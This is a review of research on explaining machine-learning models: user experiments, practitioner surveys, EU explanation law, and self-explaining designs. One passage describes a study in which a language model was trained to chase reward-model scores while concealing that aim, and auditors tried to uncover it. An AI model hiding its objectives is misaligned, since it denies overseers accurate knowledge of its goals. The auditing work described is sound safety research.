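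Nanda doubts that even accurate descriptions of single neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with another. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, which can form about two trillion pairs. If 2–4% of the poles are not understood, that leaves 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained. Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

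Cammarata expects the opposite. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer makes the neighbouring ones easier, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. As researchers map more of a network, they could test this by recording how long people and AI tools take to explain each neuron and how many explanations fail on new text.

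## Experiments on the skill people need to use explanations

Automation can make explanations easier to produce, but people still have to read them correctly. Researchers have tested how well data scientists, students, clinicians and agent developers do this, using experiments that measure different outcomes. For example, a heat map over an X-ray may help a doctor feel that she understands the system, predict its output for the next patient, or make better diagnoses because she can tell when to ignore the system. People can achieve one of these outcomes without the others, and most experiments measure only one or two.

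### Data scientists reading standard tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a generalised additive model, which is readable because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five had SHAP plots of a model made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

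The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about common problems and built six of those problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This change, which imitated a crude way of filling in missing values, made the predictions jump at age 38. Participants answered a question related to each problem and got credit if they showed any sign of confusion or suspicion, or of wanting more tests.

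Even so, they identified only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Ten noticed that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Noticing these two problems probably depends more on general experience than on reading plots. The other four problems were in the data itself, and participants found one of them on average. Four people questioned the ages, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

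Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Kaur and colleagues call this over-trust because people used the plots to explain away suspicious results instead of investigating them.

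They then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same models and tools. For about half the respondents, they rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but did not rate the explanations as significantly less reasonable or the model as significantly less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds thought the model was ready.

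Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described the score axis on plots of single decisions, and 1.9% did so for each of the two other kinds of plot. About half didn't understand the axes at all. People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, and with less mental effort, which is some evidence for using readable models. But the tools also drew their plots differently, which may account for part of the difference. Neither model was a deep network, and both used inputs with familiar names, such as age and education. Explanations of a network's internal values would probably be harder to read.

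### Students predicting a classifier

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so the participants were not typical of the public. The models were networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted income from census data.

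One of their tests had four stages:

1. The student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's outputs for new examples.
3. The student studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations.
4. The student repeated the predictions from the second stage.

In the other test, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In both tests, the model was wrong as often as it was right, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

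The students tried LIME and four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as "the review contains this word". The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that reverses the output. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest example. The composite method combines LIME with the other three. The table gives the average change in students' accuracy after they saw explanations, and their average ratings of how well the explanations showed the model's reasons.

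| Method | Change, reviews (points) | Change, census data (points) | Rating out of 7, reviews | Rating out of 7, census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Before seeing explanations, students predicted correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for census data. The only statistically significant change in the table is LIME's gain on census data, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes significantly improved predictions for edited inputs, by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and we would expect about one by chance if none of the methods worked. The intervals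 are wide, so some of the other methods may help.

The composite received some of the highest ratings but improved predictions for census data by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence in individual answers that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly. A developer who chooses the method whose explanations users like most might therefore choose one that doesn't help them.

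One film review shows how an explanation can be correct but useless for prediction. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the rule no longer applied. LIME gave small weights to five words, including the three that changed, which suggested the output would stay the same, but it became negative. After seeing explanations, students gave the right answer 7 times out of 13.

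Elton uses this experiment as evidence for self-explaining AI and mentions only LIME's improvement. The prototype result is arguably more relevant to his argument, because a prototype network is designed to supply its own explanations.

### Non-specialists and game-playing agents

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people at a university, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game.

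The agent had learned with its reward split into six parts, and each bar showed the agent's estimate of future reward from one part, such as destroying enemy forts. The maps showed how these estimates changed when the researchers altered an object, for instance by removing a tank or changing its health.

After 14 turns, participants wrote a description of how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored it against a list of correct ideas. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group. The two kinds seemed to teach different things. All eight people who noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its allies, even when it was attacking enemies, had seen reward bars. The agent had learned to predict these penalties while it was sometimes choosing actions at random, including attacks on allies, and it kept predicting them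 after the random actions stopped. About two-thirds of the people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death had seen saliency maps.

Participants also predicted each action before they saw the explanation for it, so an explanation could help only with later turns. Their accuracy varied widely from turn to turn, with no sign of improvement in any group. On at least three turns, the agent made a counter-intuitive choice and none of the four groups did better than guessing. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. On one of these, the control group could use the simple rule that the agent attacks the weakest enemy, while some participants with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account.

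At every turn, seeing both explanations also slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays that each explanation caused by itself. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. More complete explanations helped people describe the agent but didn't reliably help them predict it.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), had a similar result for prediction. People could match saliency maps to the Pac-Man scenes they came from, but the maps were no more helpful than ordinary screenshots for predicting the agent's behaviour. Without the screenshot group, a reader might have credited the maps with predictions that people could make from the game alone.

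### Clinicians and a biased model

A clinician may not need to predict a model's behavior in general if its explanations show when to distrust it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

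Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. According to Michigan Engineering, the explanations highlighted the areas of the X-ray that the model had used most. They were meant to help clinicians notice when the model was relying on the wrong things.

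| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would undo less than two-thirds of the harm.

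This is the strongest test of decisions among these experiments, because it was large, randomised and included a group that saw the same predictions without explanations. But it used written cases instead of real patients, and tested only one style of explanation. To benefit from a heat map, a clinician has to recognise that the highlighted area is medically irrelevant and then give the prediction less weight. Jabbour and colleagues' main results don't show which of these steps failed.

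Results from other kinds of decision are similar. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Explanations may still help in some cases, but developers shouldn't assume that adding them will improve decisions. They may even make people less critical. Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which making a model more transparent led people to follow its mistakes, because they had too much information to take in.

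### Developers looking for faults in agents

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with LangXRL, a system that explains an agent's actions in words. It removes an object from what the agent observes and checks whether the agent's decision changes. It then fills in a template to produce sentences like "I observed a pedestrian moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." Users can also edit the agent's past observations and see how its actions change.

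The study had 14 participants, seven who developed agents and seven who used them. The tasks were driving in a simulated town and fighting small battles in the video game StarCraft II. For comparison, participants used an earlier method that had learned to imitate explanations written by people and presented its own as plain text.

To test fault-finding, the researchers overrode the agents' decisions at ten moments in each task. In the driving task, the seven developers used LangXRL to find 61 of the 70 planted faults (87.1%), compared with a reported 66.2% for the other method. The developers also flagged 33 other decisions as faulty, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of them were faults.

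All the participants then controlled one vehicle or soldier alongside the agents. They reached their destination in 90.3% of drives after using LangXRL and 68.4% after using the other method. In StarCraft II, their teams won 65.2% of games after using LangXRL and 51.5% after using the other method. The differences are 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, but the paper's abstract gives gains of 25.1% and 16.9%, which match neither the absolute nor the relative differences. The 66.2% is also puzzling, since no whole number of faults out of 70 gives that percentage.

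The study's design gives more important reasons for caution. Every participant used both methods, and Wu and colleagues do not describe randomising the order, so practice may have improved the results for whichever method came second. Both methods gave verbal explanations, but only LangXRL let users edit observations, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the words. It also had no group without explanations.

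The planted faults may have been unusually easy to find as well. The agent did not choose the overridden actions, so an explanation of its reasons would fit them badly. One developer said that explanations made sense for normal decisions but not for abnormal ones. If an agent had instead learned to brake for harmless shadows, its explanation would match its action, and the developer would have to recognise that the reason itself was bad.

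### Specialists auditing a language model

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave specialists a harder problem. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when that didn't help the user, and to conceal this aim. Four teams of researchers, who didn't know how the model had been trained, had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it.

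Three of the teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Lindsey and colleagues, who had earlier used attribution graphs to analyse a similar model, knew what they were looking for. These teams did not, so their success is better evidence that specialists can find a hidden objective.

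The result is weaker evidence for any particular tool. The successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and the data contained documents describing the biases that the model had learned to exploit. A model might develop an unwanted aim without any such documents in its training data. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

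The work is affordable for an important model but not for routine checks. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, an audit by four specialists working three eight-hour days would cost $9,600. That figure excludes the cost of training the sparse autoencoders and assumes that the developer will give auditors full access.

### How far training helps

Experience seems to make people read explanations more critically. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between these people could explain the pattern. The pattern also had exceptions, such as a respondent with four years' experience who saw nothing wrong with the rearranged plots.

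The evidence for short tutorials is less encouraging. Kaur and colleagues gave participants a tutorial that explained the values in the plots, but few could describe those values afterwards. Anderson and colleagues began with 20 minutes of instruction and practice, but participants' predictions didn't improve over 14 turns. Hase and Bansal tested whether students understood the explanation method and excluded two who scored poorly. The remaining students still gained little from most methods, so misunderstanding the instructions probably isn't the whole problem.

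Tutorials may help people operate a tool even if they don't fully understand it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten practitioners as they used a new tool. Most answered questions successfully but struggled with background ideas, such as how likely each class is before the model sees any evidence. The paper concludes that even experienced users need a well-designed tutorial.

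None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different amounts of training, so they can't show how many hours it takes to become competent or whether more training would prevent over-trust. They were also short, lasting from under an hour to a few days. Kaur et al. and Wu et al. both note that people might behave differently over months of use. By then, a developer might have learned which explanations to distrust, or might have stopped checking them.

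A more useful experiment would randomly vary how much training participants receive and include a group that sees only the system's outputs. It would record participants' confidence, predictions, decisions and time spent. The system would need faults it had learned itself, because spotting an action someone inserted may take a different skill.

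## Surveys and records of use in organisations

Evidence on whether organisations use explanations in ordinary work comes mainly from interviews and small surveys. Experiments show only whether explanations help with a task that a researcher has set.

### Engineers as the main users

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reported interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations had used them. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice.

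The most common users were the engineers who built the models. They used explanations to find faults and to check that a model made sense before release. Attribution was the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values. Some loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators saw explanations too, but the people affected by the decisions rarely did. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a whole model.

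One company computed Shapley values for credit-risk models so that analysts could check whether each model relied on the factors a person would use. The company found that LIME's explanations were often counterintuitive. The error could have been in LIME or in the model, so choosing the more intuitive method might hide the faults the analysts were looking for.

Another company, which detected smiles in videos of drivers, learned something from the heat maps for a single video but found no useful way to combine maps from 100 million frames. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation took too long, and many of the drivers it picked out were unusual cases that influenced everyone's premium.

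### Methods that contradict one another

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, all of whom used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

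To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues took the k most important inputs according to each of two methods, A and B, and calculated

agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k.

If two explanation methods each list their top five inputs and three inputs appear in both lists, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts an input only if it has the same rank in both lists. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this stricter measure for the top 11 words. On images, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

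When two explanation methods disagree, both may be correct, because they may measure different things. Shapley values, for example, depend on how an "absent" feature is defined. But a data scientist who has to act on the result still needs to decide which measure matters.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies (24 elsewhere in the paper). Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and Gradient × Input, a simple gradient method, in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

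Fourteen participants had faced such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no way to decide; and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that is only 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make it easier to choose between methods, but they can also agree on a wrong explanation.

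### Practitioner surveys of 2025 and 2026

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Thirty-four had used post-hoc methods, and the other nine had used only models that people can read directly. The table shows the difficulties they reported, and respondents could choose more than one.

| Difficulty | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of readable models only (9) |
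|---|---|---|
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Found results hard to understand or explain to end users | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Had trouble fitting the method into existing work | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Had trouble with computing resources or data | 29.4% | 0% |
| Did not know which method to choose | 23.5% | 11.1% |

The two groups differ most clearly in trouble with computing and data. If both had the same 29.4% chance of such trouble, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of the nine users of readable models had any. But the two groups may have worked on different problems, and the question covered computing and data together.

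Users of post-hoc methods most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence that the methods are useful, because the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed were also confident about plots they misread.

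Engineers and researchers were still the most common intended audience, at 61.8%, but half the respondents also had experts in other fields in mind. That audience looks broader than the one Bhatt and colleagues found. However, 70.6% of the post-hoc users worked at universities and only six people worked in industry, so the difference may come from the sample. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommenders, still cites the findings of Bhatt and Kaur and their colleagues as the general picture. The recent evidence shows little sign of a major change, but none of it repeats the earlier interviews with a comparable sample.

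None of these studies sampled developers at random, so they also cannot show what share of developers go without post-hoc explanation. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for monitoring explanations in companies, describes SHAP and LIME as widely deployed. The claim that most developers go without explanation may therefore be true of circuit analysis but not of simple attribution.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

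Developers who want an explanation method that helps its users have few tests to guide them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people. Three reviewers read each of these papers, discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested explanations on people.

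The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also miss experiments described only in the body of a paper.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 11% claimed to include a user study. The model's answers matched a person's in 88% of 25 checks. For reinforcement learning, Suh and colleagues cite a smaller review in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing.

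Some of the existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found papers that only asked participants whether something was explainable, or compared a new explanation with an obviously bad one. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

### What a refused customer has a right to know

EU credit decisions show what an explanation may have to do outside an engineering team. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice considered a mobile phone operator's refusal to give a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an earlier ruling had established that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make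 a contract.

Dun & Bradstreet told a woman that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. An Austrian court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had predicted her behaviour. A second court saw clear signs that the company's information was also untrue, because it showed that she had very good credit standing, while the company had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

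An expert appointed by the second court listed what she would need:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the formula
- the value it had assigned her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted her to be able to check the answer against a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

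The EU Court of Justice held that the EU's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret cannot simply refuse to explain, but must take the claim to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

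An attribution score would not meet these requirements by itself. The imaginary lender described earlier requires an income and either a guarantor or a deposit. Suppose an applicant has a guarantor and a deposit but no income, so the lender refuses her. If "absent" means 0, all three of her Shapley values are 0, because adding her guarantor and deposit never changes the output. The scores don't show that an income would have got her the loan.

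If each absent input is instead set by a fair coin toss, the scores are −11/24 for income and 1/24 each for the guarantor and the deposit. These do point to the missing income, but they still don't show that an income would be enough to reverse the decision. Running the system again with an income added does show this. The applicant would also need to know whether the lender had recorded her data correctly, and to have some assurance that the explanation describes the system that refused her.

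Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, explains that the article also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. In such cases, explaining the system's score does not explain how the person used it.

Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* originally set a general start date of 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. A regulation that came into force in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. But the law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, says that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though its practical effect on credit scoring may remain uncertain until the related rules apply.

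A legal duty to explain a system may also lead developers to supply whatever explanation is easiest to produce. In an experiment reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), policies required developers to explain an image-based system. They highlighted parts of the image in 98% of their solutions, mostly with ready-made tools and often without telling users how to interpret the highlighting.

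### Whether cost is prohibitive

None of these surveys or interview studies reports what an organisation spent on explanations, how many staff worked on them or what they cost to run, though companies may have unpublished figures. The evidence shows that some costs cause problems, but not that they are prohibitive. Showing that would require comparing them with a budget or the value of the explanation.

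The comparison could differ greatly between methods. For the seven-input model that Krishna and colleagues asked people about, exact Shapley values require 128 evaluations if absent inputs are given fixed values, or about 0.13 seconds at a millisecond each. Analysing a language model by hand might cost $1,200 per satisfying explanation, on the rough estimate given earlier. If one such explanation in a hundred prevented a fault, the work would pay for itself when a fault cost more than $120,000. The work might therefore be worthwhile for a bank's main lending model but not for a film recommender.

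The 29.4% of post-hoc users who had trouble with computing or data still used the methods. That group would not include developers who gave up earlier. The insurer's slow calculation is better evidence that such difficulties can prevent a particular use.

The evidence that distrust is an obstacle is at least as strong as the evidence that computing demands are. More respondents had trouble checking explanations than had trouble with computing or data, and some of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied had experts review explanations before showing them to users. However, distrust is partly a matter of resources too, since a team might trust a method if it had the resources to test it. These results therefore fit the critics' complaint about checking better than their complaint about computation.

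Lack of demand explains less, at least among the people interviewed. The data scientists without explanation tools wanted them for finding faults, monitoring models, passing audits and answering customers. But Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, conducted those interviews, and its contacts may have been unusually interested. Among Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents, only three of the 34 post-hoc users aimed to comply with regulations, so legal pressure seems to have mattered little. Bhatt and colleagues found many organisations still using simpler methods such as logistic regression, probably because they were easier to interpret.

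Secrecy can also prevent explanation even when the computation is easy. Three organisations told Bhatt and colleagues they were concerned about privacy, since explanations can reveal information about a model or its training data. *Transparent AI* (2025) adds that staff may resist explanations for fear of exposing errors or bias. In the Austrian case, the expert's list suggests that the company used a formula that assigned values to ranges of data, which is much easier to explain than a deep network. The company still argued that trade secrecy allowed it to tell the customer nothing more.

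## Systems built to explain themselves

Some critics of post-hoc explanation want developers to use readable models wherever a decision has serious consequences. Others accept that many systems will be opaque networks but want to train them to produce explanations. Both proposals require more work before or during training in the hope of needing less afterwards.

### Rudin's case for readable models

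Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. The simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user can't tell which.

Two models can also agree while using different information. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the journalists' model could have used race even if COMPAS did not.

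She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Having fewer inputs also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff enter 130 items and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

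A program called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this are hard in the worst case, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward data. Rudin concedes that readable models can require a lot of computation and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts who could build them. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for important decisions because a flawed model would cost more.

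Rudin's evidence is strongest for data whose inputs are meaningful in themselves, such as age. COMPAS is an imperfect example, because experts designed it by hand and, as she acknowledges, it would probably be readable if it were not secret. She suggests banning opaque models from certain important decisions when a readable model is equally accurate. A weaker rule would require developers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

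### Elton's reply and his three safeguards

Elton agrees that post-hoc explanations often mislead but doubts that readable models can replace deep networks for images and language. He notes that even heavily compressed networks need at least 100,000 weights to do well on ImageNet. Human brains are opaque too, but people trust one another, partly because they can explain their decisions. That trust depends on believing that the explanation is honest and describes how the person actually decided. Elton therefore proposes three safeguards for networks that explain themselves.

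One is to measure the link between the explanation and the decision. His example is a type of network that examines lung nodules on medical scans. One branch predicts whether a nodule is cancerous, and another rates visual attributes such as its texture and roundness. The networks' developers said that the ratings explained the diagnosis because the branches share their early layers. Elton objects that they gave no evidence of this, and proposes scoring each attribute A by

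R(A) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A),

where Lᵢ is the i-th value in the last shared layer and D is the diagnosis. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An attribute scores highly if the same shared values carry information about both it and the diagnosis.

Like a probe, this score detects only correlation. If cancerous nodules usually have an unusual texture, a shared value that tracks texture produces a high score even if the diagnosis branch ignores it. Changing the value and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a better test. Elton also suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If that model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something else. This comparison could show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that it is correct.

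The other safeguards are an estimate of uncertainty for both the decision and the explanation, and a warning when an input is unlike the training data. The system could give this warning when an input falls outside the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples. This would miss some unfamiliar inputs, because a point halfway between two clusters of examples lies inside the region but may resemble neither. Elton proposes the safeguards but does not test them.

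### A linear model with changing weights

In a linear model, each input has a fixed weight, so a reader can see how much it contributes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept this form but let the weights vary:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input, and a network computes the concept's weight θᵢ(x) separately for each input. The explanation is the list of concepts and their weights. Setting a weight to 0 removes that concept without creating the unfamiliar images that result from hiding pixels.

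The weights could still be misleading. The function f(x) = x² fits this form with θ(x) = x and h(x) = x. At x = 3, the explanation gives a weight of 3, but the slope is 6, so a small change in x has twice the effect that the weight suggests. Training therefore includes the penalty

λ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J(x) contains the slopes of the concepts with respect to the inputs. In the example J = 1, so the penalty is 3λ. A larger λ makes the weights behave more like true slopes, but limits what the network can learn.

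On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the largest λ tested. On small colour photographs it was 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of that size, though the best networks of the time did much better. When they added noise that hardly affected a digit classifier's output, several post-hoc explanations changed considerably, while explanations from the new design were much more stable. But stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable.

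If nobody supplies the concepts, the network learns its own, and a person has to work out what they mean from the examples that activate them most. One concept learned from digits seemed to represent diagonal strokes, as in a 7. These labels can be wrong in the same ways as labels for sparse autoencoder features.

### Concepts that people choose in advance

A concept bottleneck model avoids this naming problem by learning concepts from labelled examples. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the network into two stages. The first predicts the concepts from an image, and the second predicts the answer using only those concepts. They tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

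The two stages were trained in three ways. Independent training trains the second stage on the true concepts, while sequential training uses the first stage's predictions. Joint training adjusts both stages together and balances errors in the answer against errors in the concepts. For comparison, linear probes were trained to read the same concepts from a standard network.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Error in clinical concepts | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
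|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, with probes | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy for birds but not for X-rays. In both tasks, it predicted the concepts better than probes did. Koh and colleagues also used probes on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's design, where the error in clinical concepts was 0.676, almost the same as for a standard network. Designing a network to explain itself evidently doesn't ensure that it learns the concepts a doctor would use.

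Users can change a predicted concept and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting two of the ten concepts, which reduced the error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They took the corrections from the dataset, so the test doesn't show how well a person would correct concepts in a clinic. When joint training gave the concepts too little weight, substituting their true values slightly increased the error.

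The labels could be expensive. If a radiologist took five seconds per concept, labelling all the X-rays would take about 505 hours and cost $50,500 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. But the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network, which would reduce the cost to about $12,600. Radiologists also assess these concepts when they grade arthritis, so they may already have done some of the work.

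### Concepts that carry hidden information

A bottleneck can let through information that its concepts don't describe. Suppose the first stage gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. A reader would take both values to mean yes, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this concept leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of models that learn concepts from labels.

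*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. A model with graded concept values still achieved high accuracy, so the values must have carried other information. Rounding them to yes or no reduced accuracy to nearly 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts. But rounding doesn't always prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) finds that even random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Ten such concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, which a second stage could use as a code.

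*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model achieves 85%, the leakage is 5 percentage points. When a model has leakage, correcting a concept can make its answer worse, because the true value replaces a number that contained extra information. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), several designs responded almost identically to corrections on a dataset where all of them retained little irrelevant information.

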